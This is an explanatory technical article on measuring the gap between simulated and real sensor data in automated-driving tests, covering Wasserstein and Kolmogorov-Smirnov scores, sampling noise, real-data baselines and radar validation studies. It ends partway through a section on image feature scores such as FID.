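# Measuring the shift between simulated and real driving data, and what small shift scores show about safety

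## Simulated data, real data and the gap between them

Driving software turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking commands. In a modular system, separate programs find objects and lane markings in the sensor data (perception), estimate the vehicle's position (localisation), choose a path (planning) and follow it (control). An end-to-end system replaces some or all of these stages with a neural network that maps camera images or other readings straight to driving commands. Developers train and test both kinds partly on real roads and recordings and partly in simulation, where a computer model of the road, the traffic and the vehicle's sensors generates the readings.

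Road driving alone gives too little evidence about rare events. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) write in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that showing a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' takes hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, and a change to the software can require new evidence. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) says it has driven nearly 200 million miles (about 320 million km) without a human driver and billions of miles in simulation. Its newest simulator can also generate events that a fleet will almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

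Simulation is also useful because real tests can be expensive and dangerous. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) drove a full-size car running the open-source Apollo software towards a pedestrian dummy at a Californian test site. About eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half day for around 25 runs. The team had already simulated 1,294 variations of the same scenario. *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022) points out that a simulator can also produce labelled training data in bulk, whereas people usually have to annotate real recordings.

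### What a simulator has to imitate

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts, any of which can be real or simulated: the scene (road layout, weather, light), the other road users, the sensors, localisation, the vehicle's dynamics, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each part can introduce error. Fremont's team found that their simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. They also listed GPS error, which can give the real car a different starting point, and the use of different hardware to run Apollo, the driving software, in the two settings, which affects timing.

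Sensors are a large part of the difficulty. A lidar sends out pulses of light, usually infrared, and computes the distance to a surface from the time the reflection takes to return. The simplest simulated lidar traces a straight ray for each pulse and records a point wherever the ray meets a surface, but real pulses sometimes return nothing. *LiDARsim* (2020) reports about 10% fewer points in real scans than in ray-traced copies. To correct for this, it uses a neural network trained on real scans to predict which rays to drop.

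The sim-to-real gap is any difference between what a simulation produces and what the corresponding real situation produces. This deliberately broad definition includes both a single missing lidar point and a simulated pedestrian who never hesitates. Whether a difference matters depends on what the simulation is used for. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with practitioners at nine companies, who thought a simulator could be adequate for testing planning but still unfit for testing perception.

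*Physical AI* (2026) divides the gap into three sources and gives a check for each. For vehicle dynamics, engineers replay identical commands in simulation and on hardware and compare the responses. For sensors, they compare readings taken in matched situations. The third source is the mix of situations, since a simulator may contain the wrong proportion of night scenes or narrow streets even if it renders each one perfectly. Engineers check this by breaking down the test results by condition. A score that compares two whole data sets combines the last two sources, so a large value may result from a poor lidar model or only from too many motorway scenes in the simulation.

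According to the same source, any kind of gap grows in closed-loop tests, where the vehicle's actions change its next sensor readings. A slight steering error moves the car, so the next camera image comes from a slightly wrong position, and the next steering command is based on that image.

### False confidence and false alarms

The gap can make a test result misleading in two ways, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call false confidence and false alarms. If simulated tyres grip a wet road better than real ones, engineers would have false confidence in a car that stops short of a crossing in every simulated run but slides into it on the street. A rendering fault that makes the shadow under a bridge look like a solid object could cause a false alarm, in which the simulated car brakes hard for nothing and engineers spend a week on a fault that no real car would show.

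One set of experiments found both failures that occurred only in simulation and failures that occurred only in the real world. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small camera-and-lidar car around an indoor track with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy of the car and room. On the harder obstacle layout, an end-to-end network left the track in all five simulated runs and in none of the five real ones. On the same layout, a modular system had no failures in eight simulated runs but failed in four of eight real ones, with two collisions and two departures from the track.

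To find the cause, they bypassed the modular system's perception and gave its planner the true obstacle positions. All eight runs then succeeded in both settings, so the failures came from perception. Under identical throttle commands, the simulated car travelled about 30% too far, and its left turns were about 45% too tight. These errors in its dynamics changed no verdicts in this test, but the much less visible error in the simulated lidar changed four.

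The direction of the simulator's error also changed between rooms. In the first room, the simulator had seemed too harsh on the end-to-end network, but in a second room with an unfamiliar background, the same network passed all three simulated runs and failed all three real ones. These are a few runs with a toy-sized car, so they are weak evidence of how often each error occurs on real roads, but they show that one general correction for harshness or leniency would not work.

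The older track tests with the full-size car support the same conclusion. Fremont's team chose two test cases that were unsafe in simulation and ran them eight times on the track; three of the runs were safe. Of 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, one was unsafe. In that run, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, measured between their centres, compared with 5.85 m in simulation and a safety threshold of 2.5 m. In two other runs of the same case, the closest distances were 5.73 m and 6.36 m. Because real runs of the same case vary, comparing one simulated run with one real run cannot separate the sim-to-real gap from ordinary variation.

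Test results also differ between simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car left its lane in two of them but not in the third. On average across their experiments, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were of the kind that recurs in others. They treat the rest as artefacts. This is a sensible working rule, but all three simulators can have the same flaw, and a failure that only one reproduces may still be real.

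### Distributions, samples and what a score compares

Comparing simulated and real runs one by one is slow, and a given real scene often has no simulated copy. A shift score instead compares whole collections of data. It is a number that measures how far apart the simulated and real distributions are.

A distribution describes how often each possible value occurs. For example, the distribution of distance to the nearest object ahead gives the share of all driving time when that object is 10 to 11 m away, 11 to 12 m away, and so on. Engineers don't observe the distribution directly. They have a sample, which is a finite set of recorded values, and a different week of driving would give a somewhat different sample.

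The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the share of the data at or below each value. For five recorded distances of 12, 20, 20, 35 and 60 m, the CDF is 0 below 12 m and rises to 0.2 at 12 m. It reaches 0.6 at 20 m, because three of the five distances are 20 m or less, and 1 at 60 m. Two common shift scores, the Wasserstein-1 distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, measure how far apart two CDFs are.

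A marginal distribution is the distribution of one quantity without regard to its relation to others. That relation can matter more for safety than either quantity alone. In a hypothetical simulator, the car travels at 10 m/s with a 15 m gap to the vehicle ahead in half of the recorded moments, and at 30 m/s with a 60 m gap in the other half. The real data reverses the pairing, with a 60 m gap at 10 m/s and a 15 m gap at 30 m/s. Speed and gap each have the same marginal distribution in both datasets, so a shift score computed on each quantity separately is zero. But the simulated car is always at least 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, while the real car is only 0.5 seconds behind it half the time.

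Before computing a shift score, researchers have to choose a representation, which is the quantity they calculate from the raw sensor data and then compare between simulation and reality. It may be a single range measurement, a feature vector (a list of numbers that a neural network derives from an image) or a reward (a number that rates how good a situation or action is). The score can only reflect differences that the representation preserves. If the representation is the average brightness of an image, the score won't reflect the difference between a pedestrian and a bollard of the same shade.

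### Two kinds of shift

Let X be an observation and Y the true state of the world. Their joint distribution is the product of P(X), how often each observation occurs, and P(Y | X), how likely each state is given the observation. Either factor can differ between simulation and reality.

Machine-learning researchers call a change in P(X) alone covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it as a change in the inputs while the labelling rule stays the same. A simulator with too much rain is an example, provided that each reading means the same thing as it does on the road. A change in P(Y | X) is a conditional shift, more often called concept shift, in which the same reading means something different. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) defines the pure case, in which P(X) does not change.

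If a simulator returns a lidar point from every surface within range, a lane with no returns 60 m ahead must be empty, but on a real road that lane sometimes contains a dark car. Dark surfaces reflect weakly, and, as *SurfFill* (2025) explains, a return too faint to stand out from background noise gives no measurement. Shiny paint can also act like a mirror and send the pulse elsewhere. In tests for *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021), the front of a car could disappear from the lidar data at 25 to 30 m, depending on its paint and orientation, while a car's rear with its reflective number plate stayed detectable beyond 110 m. Rain makes the problem worse. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows two cars side by side on a rainy day, the white one with a normal set of points and the black one with almost none.

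*An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* describes a night test in Nevada with a black car and a white car of the same model. The black car's reflections were weaker, but the lidar recorded about as many points from it as from the white car at distances up to 100 m. The target car drove ahead of the lidar, so the lidar probably faced its rear and number plate, which may partly explain the difference from the earlier measurements.

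Older simulators left out the effect of a material's reflectivity on lidar. *Precise Synthetic Image and LiDAR (PreSIL) Dataset for Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2019), which presents a synthetic data set built from a video game, acknowledges that its point clouds ignore reflectivity. In 2022 the widely used simulator CARLA still dropped lidar points at random, whatever the material. Better models are possible because manufacturers' specification sheets often list a lidar's maximum range by the reflectance of the target, as *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities* notes. But practitioners still included materials and reflections among the difficulties they described to Song and colleagues in 2026.

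The example below uses invented numbers to show why the distinction matters for a shift score. Each "look" is one lidar check of the lane at 60 m, and the driving software treats the lane as empty whenever a look gets no returns.

| | Looks with no return | Car present, given no return | Difference from simulator in share of looks with no return | Missed cars per 10,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
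| Simulator | 90% | 0% | – | 0 |
| Real road with less traffic | 97% | 0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Real road with some dark cars | 90% | 0.2% | 0 | 18 |

The shift score is zero for the road with dark cars, where 18 cars are missed, and higher for the quiet road, which has no missed cars. A larger sample would not reveal the problem, because the readings occur equally often in simulation and on the road with dark cars. A richer representation might reveal it, such as one that includes the camera image, where the dark car is visible. Otherwise someone has to find out what was really in the lane. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learned model because the change lies outside what the model learned from, and coping with it takes further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples.

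### From a score to a failure rate

An argument from a small shift score to road safety involves five statements. The "component under test" is the part of the driving software that the test evaluates, from a single object detector to a whole driving policy. A "failure event" is the outcome that the safety claim concerns, such as a collision or a missed pedestrian.

1. The score is small on the samples of simulated and real data at hand.
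2. The distance between the two distributions behind those samples is small.
3. The component under test gives the same outputs on simulated data as on real data.
4. The vehicle drives in the same way in simulation and on the road.
5. Failure events on the road are rare enough to be acceptable.

Each step from one statement to the next needs its own support.

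## The Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic on one sensor quantity

The simplest shift score compares one quantity, such as the measured range to the car ahead, in simulated and real data. Let F be the CDF of the simulated values and G the CDF of the real values. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

KS = sup |F(x) − G(x)|

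Here "sup", short for supremum, means in practice the maximum over all values of x. KS is 0 for identical CDFs and 1 when every value in one data set lies below every value in the other. The Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) is the area between the curves:

W1 = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

W1 is also the least average distance by which the simulated values must move to reproduce the real distribution. For a single quantity, keeping the values in order minimizes this distance. If the two samples are the same size, the smallest simulated value moves to the smallest real value, the next smallest to the next, and so on, and W1 is the mean absolute difference between the paired values.

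Suppose a simulator produces ranges of 10, 12, 14 and 16 m, and the real sensor records 11, 13, 15 and 21 m. The sorted pairs differ by 1, 1, 1 and 5 m, so W1, the mean difference, is 8/4 = 2 m. The area between the curves is also 2 m. F is 0.25 higher than G from 10 to 11 m, 12 to 13 m, 14 to 15 m and 16 to 21 m, a total of 8 m, and the curves coincide everywhere else. KS, the largest vertical gap, is 0.25.

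If the last real reading changes from 21 m to 121 m, the last pair differs by 105 m and W1 rises to 108/4 = 27 m. KS stays at 0.25, because one real reading in four still lies above 16 m and KS does not depend on how far above.

### Where the two scores disagree

Two faults in a simulated range sensor show how far the two scores can diverge. In the first, the real sensor measures a fixed target with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 m, and the simulator reproduces the noise but adds 0.1 m to every reading. In the second, the simulator is perfect except that 1% of its readings are 100 m too long, which makes them longer than any correct reading.

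| Fault in the simulated ranges | W1 | KS |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias of 0.1 m, noise of 0.02 m | 0.1 m | about 0.99 |
| 1% of readings 100 m too long | 1 m | about 0.01 |

KS is close to its maximum of 1 for the bias because the two bell curves are five standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. About 99.4% of the real readings lie below the midpoint between the curves' centres, compared with only 0.6% of the simulated ones. With less noise, KS would be even closer to 1, however small the bias. W1 ranks the faults in the opposite order because it multiplies the share of bad readings by the size of their error.

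Neither ranking is right for every purpose. A bias of 0.1 m hardly matters to a car following another at 60 m, but it could matter a good deal to a car parking against a wall. The 100 m errors could make the car ahead seem to vanish, and their effect also depends on when they occur. If they affect 1% of 10,000 frames, there are 100 bad frames. Tracking software can probably smooth over these if they are scattered singly through the drive, but if they are consecutive, at ten frames a second, the car ahead appears in the wrong place for ten seconds. Both scores are the same in either case, because a CDF contains no information about time.

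If the quantity has a limited range, a small KS also limits W1. W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves and KS is the largest vertical gap between them, so W1 is at most KS times the width of the range. For distances between 0 and 200 m, a KS of 0.01 means that W1 is at most 2 m. A small W1 does not guarantee a small KS, as the biased sensor shows.

Engineers have to decide how to treat missing readings before computing either score. A lidar pulse that returns nothing has no range. If engineers leave such pulses out, a simulator that returns a point for every pulse can score zero against a real sensor that loses 10% of them, provided the losses are equally common at all ranges. If they instead record each lost pulse as 200 m, the sensor's maximum, and the lost surfaces were all 50 m away, the same losses give a W1 of 15 m and a KS of 0.1. Neither score depends on the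 number of readings, because CDFs record only shares, so a simulated radar that reports half as many objects as the real one could still score zero on their ranges.

### Units, and what counts as small

W1 has the same units as the quantity being measured, so its numerical value depends on the unit chosen (0.1 m is 10 cm), and a W1 in metres can't be compared directly with one in degrees or decibels. KS has no units and stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the values, including a switch to logarithms.

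Converting radar power from watts to decibels (dB) can change W1 a great deal. Engineers usually use decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 3 dB is roughly a factor of 2. If a simulator halves the power of every echo, each echo is 3 dB too weak, so W1 is 3 dB. In watts, W1 for the same data would come almost entirely from the few strongest echoes.

One common way to judge whether W1 is small is to divide it by the standard deviation of the real data. The result depends heavily on which data are used to compute the standard deviation. If the ranges measured on a drive are spread evenly between 0 and 100 m, their standard deviation is about 29 m, and a bias of 0.1 m is only 0.003 standard deviations. For repeated readings of one target with 0.02 m of noise, the same bias is 5 standard deviations. Neither figure shows whether the driving software can tolerate an error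 of 0.1 m, because that depends on how the software uses the range.

### The area metric

Engineers who check simulations of physical systems arrived at W1 under another name. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, measure the mismatch between a model and observations by the area between the predicted CDF and the CDF of the observed values. For one quantity, this area validation metric is exactly W1. (With several quantities there is no single sorted order, and the distance takes more work to compute.)

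They chose the area metric partly because it has the same units as the measured quantity, so an engineer can read an error of 2 m as an ordinary difference. The metric also works with very little data. In one of their examples, the prediction is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2, and the only observation is 4. The area is 2, which is the difference between the observation and the predicted mean.

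Ferson and colleagues also call the metric objective, since the area is the same whoever computes it. This is true once the quantity and the data are fixed, but an analyst's choice of quantity or data can move the score, from 0 to 15 m in the example of the lost lidar pulses.

The same paper describes a weather model that gets a perfect score but is useless for forecasting any given day. The model predicts the temperature of every day in a year, but its seasons are reversed, so it forecasts summer heat in winter. The predicted and observed distributions over the whole year still match, so the area between them is zero. A simulated sensor can fail in the same way if its errors at short range and at long range cancel in the pooled distribution.

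Their method for combining observations that have different predictions can expose such a fault. To apply it to driving, engineers would simulate each recorded moment many times to get a predicted CDF for that moment, then replace each real reading with the share of its own simulated readings that lie at or below it. If the simulator is right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of the real readings in the lowest tenth of their predicted distributions. A reading of 30 m where the simulations cluster around 60 m gives a share near 0, even if 30 m is a common range elsewhere on the drive. However, the result is no longer in metres, and someone has to reconstruct each moment in simulation.

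### Separating bias from scatter

The area metric can miss errors in spread. In the example with a single observation of 4, the area would still be 2 if the prediction's standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.2. When two CDFs do not cross, the area between them equals the difference between their means, whatever their shapes. A simulator with far too little noise can therefore score the same as one with the right amount, as long as both have a large enough bias.

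Rosenberger (2023), in *Metrics for Specification, Validation, and Uncertainty Prediction for Credibility in Simulation*, compared the metrics already in use for sensor models, judged the area metric the best of them and extended it to deal with this weakness. The resulting double validation metric is a pair of numbers, the bias and the corrected area metric. The bias is the area between the CDFs, counted as positive where one CDF is higher and negative where the other is. For two single CDFs, it equals the difference between the means. To get the corrected area metric, engineers shift one data set by the bias, so that the means agree, and measure the remaining area.

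In the four-reading example, the simulated mean is 13 m and the real mean is 15 m, so the bias is 2 m. Adding 2 m to each simulated range gives 12, 14, 16 and 18 m. These differ from the sorted real ranges by 1, 1, 1 and 3 m, so the corrected area is 1.5 m. W1 alone, at 2 m, does not show that a difference in shape would remain even if calibration removed the bias entirely. In general, W1 lies between the size of the bias and the sum of that size and the corrected area.

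Rosenberger applied the pair to lidar, and Elster (2025) applied it to a simulated radar in *Enhancing Radar Model Validation Methodology for Virtual Validation of Automated Driving Functions*. Elster placed a metal corner reflector, which sends radar waves back towards their source, 29.56 m from the sensor on an airfield and made five 60-second recordings. A radar of this kind divides its field of view into cells by distance, speed and angle and computes the received power in each. Elster compared the power in the cells around the reflector with the power in a simulated copy of the scene.

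The copy could not be exact because the positions of the sensor and reflector were uncertain by about 2 cm and the sensor's orientation by 0.07°. Elster therefore ran the simulation 15 times, once with the measured values and twice for each of seven measured quantities, with that quantity at its upper limit and then at its lower limit. Trying every combination of these values would have taken 2,187 runs.

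The bias was roughly 32.5 to 35 dB, which means the simulated power was too low by a factor of about 2,000 to 3,000. The corrected area was roughly 3.6 to 5 dB. Having two numbers was useful because the faults had different causes. Elster attributes the bias mainly to errors in the modelled signal processing and in its calibration, and better calibration could remove much of it. The difference in shape came partly from the simulator's ray tracing. The number of rays that hit the reflector changed between time steps, so the simulated power varied in a way that the real power did not, and a constant correction would not remove that variation.

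Elster also scored each cell separately. The largest bias, 55 dB, was in a cell at about the reflector's distance but at a different angle, where no object was visible. The simulated radar had only background noise there, while the real one recorded much more power. He infers that the reflector triggered some effect in the real sensor's signal processing that the model lacked. A single score for the whole field of view would have diluted this error among all the other cells.

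Uncertain measurements can also make a score too lenient. They are commonly represented by drawing all the CDFs that the uncertainty allows and keeping only the outer envelope, which engineers call a probability box. The area metric then counts only the space between the two boxes. Oberkampf and Ferson (2007) warn in *Model Validation under Both Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* that a score of zero then means only that there is no evidence of disagreement, not that the agreement is perfect. Elster constructed a case in which one box is much larger than the other but the two share a curve, and both parts of the double metric are zero. He therefore scored every pair of individual CDFs and looked at the spread of the results. He also checked that the two data sets had similar numbers of readings, with a working limit of 10%, because the CDFs would hide a difference in those numbers.

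### How much of a score is sampling noise

The scores so far measure the distance between two samples, but the safety argument depends on the distance between the distributions they were drawn from. Even if those distributions are identical, the score will almost never be exactly zero.

For KS, there is a standard test. Suppose that n simulated and m real readings all come independently from the same continuous distribution. For large samples, KS will then exceed

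1.36 × √((n + m) / (nm))

only about 5% of the time. A larger value is "significant at the 5% level", and the usual conclusion is that the distributions differ. With 10,000 independent frames on each side, the critical value is about 0.019.

W1 has no critical value that applies to every quantity, because its sampling noise depends on the units and spread of the data. For ranges distributed uniformly between 0 and 100 m, a standard approximation gives the averages in the last column below.

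| Independent readings in each sample | Critical value of KS at 5% | Average W1 between two samples from the same distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 4.4 m |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.44 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.044 m |

A published W1 of 0.5 m on such ranges would therefore be impressively small if each side had 100 readings, roughly what chance alone produces if each had 10,000, and clear evidence of a difference if each had a million.

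With very small samples, almost no difference is statistically significant. Four simulated and four real readings can fall in 70 orders, all equally likely if there is no shift. In 2 of the 70, or just under 3%, the simulated values are all below or all above the real ones. Any lesser separation falls short of the 5% level, so the KS of 0.25 in the hand-worked example is not statistically significant.

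Large samples have the opposite problem. If the simulated sensor with 0.02 m of noise had a bias of only 0.2 mm, KS would be about 0.004. With a million independent readings a side, the test would nearly always find this difference significant, although so small a bias would not affect any driving software. With 10,000 readings a side, the test would usually miss the error in the simulator that places 1% of its readings 100 m too far away, because that simulator's true KS is 0.01, about half the critical value.

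A non-significant result on the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not show that the simulated and real distributions are the same, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. This makes the test a poor basis for a safety claim, since a team that collects less data is more likely to get the non-significant result it wants.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before looking at the data, engineers choose a margin, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large and rejects this assumption only if the data are strong enough. In practice, engineers compute an upper confidence limit for the distance and check whether it is below the margin. Too little data leads to a failed test.

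For KS, the limit can come from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sample's CDF is likely to lie from the true one. With 10,000 independent readings from each source, the true KS is at most the observed KS plus about 0.03, with 95% confidence. If the margin is 0.05, the simulator passes with an observed KS of 0.015 and fails with 0.025. With only 100 readings from each source, this added amount grows to about 0.3, and the simulator fails even if the two samples match perfectly.

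The same procedure works for W1 if the quantity has a known maximum. Without one, no finite sample can guarantee an upper limit on W1, because a reading too rare to appear in the sample could be wrong by any amount. For lidar, the sensor's range provides the maximum. A maximum is harder to set for time to collision, which goes to infinity as two cars approach the same speed.

### Frames are not independent readings

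All of these formulas assume independent readings, but consecutive frames of a drive are correlated. If the car ahead is 40 m away in one frame, it will be close to 40 m away a tenth of a second later, so the second frame adds very little information about how often that distance occurs.

The effective sample size expresses the loss. In a simple model where each frame has a correlation of ρ with the next and the correlation fades geometrically, n frames carry as much information about the mean as

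n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.98, which at ten frames a second corresponds to a memory of about five seconds, 10,000 frames are worth about 100. If that is true on both sides, the appropriate critical value for KS is nearer 0.19 than 0.019. An observed KS of 0.05 would look overwhelming by the naive formula, when it is well within the range of chance. The correction is rough, because the effective sample size for a mean may differ from that for a rare event such as a very short range.

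Elster recorded radar data from the same empty stretch of airfield on two consecutive days, taking down the equipment in between and setting it up again on ground markings. Each run contains about 1.5 million power readings. The median bias between the two days was 0.3 dB, so W1 was typically at least 0.3 dB too. Even if the readings were spread over as much as 100 dB, KS would be at least 0.003, about twice the critical value for that many independent readings. A KS test that treated the readings as independent would therefore find a significant difference between the two days, even though the radar and the scene were the same.

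It is safer to treat the whole drive as the unit of data. In a bootstrap by drive, an analyst randomly draws as many drives as the original set contains, with replacement, so some drives may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps all the frames of each chosen drive together, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which drives are in the data. If several drives took place on the same rainy afternoon, they are not independent either, so the day is a better unit.

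W1 and KS cannot be negative, and resampling almost always gives a value above zero even when the distributions are identical, so a bootstrap interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a difference for either score. A permutation test avoids this problem. The analyst pools the simulated and real drives, reassigns the labels "simulated" and "real" at random, and counts how often the score is at least as large as the original. With three drives of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping all the labels leaves the score unchanged, so at least 2 of the 20 will match the original, and the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1. With five drives of each kind, there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.008. Recording each drive at a higher frame rate does not lower this minimum.

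*Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (Hocke, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance in an experiment with fish. The researchers trained a robotic fish in simulation to lead other fish to a series of goals, with a different control policy for each of four models of fish behaviour. They then tested each policy on live guppies in 18 trials of 15 minutes. For their main score, they counted the goals reached in each trial and computed the distance between the simulated and real counts, rather than comparing the many thousands of individual moments in the trials.

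The best of the four models had a distance of 7.8 goals, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 5.3 to 11.0. The worst had a distance of 51.3, with an interval from 44.5 to 56.6. The intervals are far enough apart to rank these two models with confidence, even though each is based on only 18 real trials. Permutation tests found a significant difference between simulation and reality for all four models.

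### Comparing real data with real data

Hocke and colleagues also measured a baseline, the distance between batches of trials in which a policy met the same simulated fish model it had trained with. It was at most 1.22 goals. When the policy met a different model, the distance was between 7.90 and 47.54 goals. The best model's distance from the live fish was 7.8 goals, which is far above the baseline and about as large as the smallest distance between two different models. The baseline is probably too low, though, because the live guppies varied more than the simulated ones, and two groups of live guppies would therefore differ more from each other than two simulated batches.

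For driving data, the corresponding baseline compares real recordings with other real recordings. It includes everything that varies between drives, whether or not a formula describes it. In *Making Automotive Radar Sensor Validation Measurements Comparable*, Elster, Staab and Peters (2023) measured several such baselines with one type of car radar, and Elster's thesis later added summary figures. The table compares these results with those for the simulated reflector.

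| Comparison | Cells included | Bias | Corrected area (scatter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real against real, five runs in a row | All | 0.16 dB (spread) | 0.05 dB (spread) |
| Real against real, equipment rebuilt the next day | All | 0.3 dB | 0.19 dB |
| Real against real, dry and rainy | All | about 1 dB | about 1 dB |
| Real against real, parked car turned to another angle | Around the car | 5.5 dB | 2.8 dB |
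| Simulated against real, corner reflector | Around the reflector | 32.5 to 35 dB | 3.6 to 5 dB |

The simulated radar's bias of more than 30 dB is many times larger than the effect of turning the car. Its scatter error is less than twice the effect of turning the car, although this comparison is only approximate because a car and a corner reflector are different targets. For the cells around a real reflector, repeated runs differed in bias by only about 0.045 dB, so random variation between recordings can explain almost none of the simulator's error there.

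Elster, Staab and Peters argue that such measurements set the best quality a simulation model can reach. If the real radar's readings change by 0.3 dB after a rebuild, a simulator with a bias of 0.1 dB against one day's data is not necessarily more accurate than one with a bias of 0.3 dB, because it may only be tuned to that day.

Their results also depend heavily on the choice of cells. Turning the parked car changed the power in the cells around it by 5.5 dB. Over the whole field of view, the effect was hardly distinguishable from the variation between repeated runs, because road and grass fill most of the cells. A simulator that got the car's angle wrong could therefore pass a comparison with the baseline on all cells but fail it badly on the cells that contain the car. Averaging over many cells can also hide variation in the real data. After the overnight rebuild, some individual cells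 close to the sensor differed by up to 15 dB, compared with at most about 5 dB between consecutive runs.

A fair baseline needs the same number of drives and frames as the comparison with the simulator, because the average W1 between two samples from the same distribution shrinks as the samples grow. Each drive must go entirely into one half of the split. If an analyst instead assigns the frames of one drive at random to the two halves, almost every frame in one half has a nearly identical frame in the other, and the baseline is close to zero.

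The choice of drives also affects whether a simulator meets the baseline. Two recordings of the same street on the same morning give a strict baseline that even a very good simulator might not meet. If the recordings come from different cities in different seasons, the baseline can be so loose that a simulator with a serious sensor fault still meets it. For a simulator meant to reproduce a particular city in winter, the suitable baseline is the difference between separate winter drives in that city.

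## Measuring shift in camera images, lidar and radar

A full-HD camera image consists of about 6.2 million numbers, three for each pixel, and a lidar scan can contain the coordinates of more than 100,000 points. W1 works for such data in principle, but no fleet records enough of it to estimate W1 in practice. To calculate W1 for images, an analyst would choose a way to measure the distance between two images, such as the total difference over all pixels, and then find the smallest total change that turns one collection of images into the other.

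### Why raw data need too many samples

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, analyse how fast a sample approaches the distribution it was drawn from. When the data vary in d dimensions, with d above 2, the error of a W1 estimated from n independent samples shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving the error takes 2^d times as much data. At d = 10 that is 1,024 times as much, so a team with 10,000 recordings would need about 10 million. For a single quantity, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), and halving it takes only 4 times as much data.

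*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains this with a counting argument. If an analyst divides the range of each quantity into ten intervals, one quantity gives 10 cells and ten quantities give 10 billion. A million recordings leave at least 99.99% of those 10 billion cells empty, and any probability in an empty cell must be moved to the nearest recording. Two samples from the same distribution are therefore far apart, and that noise can hide a simulator's true error. Choosing the recordings by hand does not help, because Weed and Bach's lower limit on the error holds for any n points.

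Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so real images vary in fewer than 6.2 million independent ways. The rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of ways the data really vary and can be much smaller. But even a street with three other cars varies in ten ways, three for each car (two position coordinates and a heading) and one for the height of the sun.

Raw pixel differences are also a poor guide to what matters on a road. Moving the camera sideways by the width of one stripe changes nearly every pixel of a zebra crossing, whereas a distant pedestrian may cover only a few dozen pixels. Every practical score therefore first converts the data into a representation, and the scores below differ mainly in what information that conversion discards.

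### One quantity at a time

The simplest approach avoids multidimensional distances altogether. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, wanted to tune a simulator so that a simulated four-legged robot moved like the real one. They recorded three features of each joint: its position, its velocity and the command to its motor. After rescaling the values so that the real data ran from −1 to 1, they computed W1 for each joint separately, averaged over the J joints and added the three averages:

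score = Σ_f (1/J) Σ_j W1(simulated feature f of joint j, real feature f of joint j)

Computing W1 for one quantity is fast because it only requires sorting, and it needs far less data than computing a joint distance. In a test where the true settings were known, tuning the simulator to minimise the score recovered five of six friction and inertia settings to within 5%, while the sixth was 16% too high.

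The score ignores relations between joints. Dao and Fern defend this by arguing that their simulator changes affect each joint's own distribution much more than the correlations between joints, which the robot's build and controller largely determine. That argument is plausible for a walking robot, but it does not apply to traffic.

Suppose a car's camera and lidar each miss the vehicle ahead in 1% of frames, both in simulation and on the road. The misses are independent in the simulator, but on the road heavy spray causes both, so they always occur together.

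| | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Road | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Both marginal distributions match, as they did for speed and gap in the earlier example, so the averaged score is zero. Yet both sensors miss the vehicle ahead at the same time 100 times more often on the road than in simulation. Averaging also reduces the effect of errors that appear in a marginal distribution. If one quantity in twelve is badly wrong, only a twelfth of its error enters the average.

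### Features from a neural network

A network that recognises objects turns each image into a feature vector before it names anything, and images with similar content tend to have similar vectors. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses 2,048 such numbers from Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs. The analyst computes the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the simulated images (s) and of the real ones (r), and combines them:

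FID = ‖μ_s − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_r − 2(Σ_s Σ_r)^(1/2))

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

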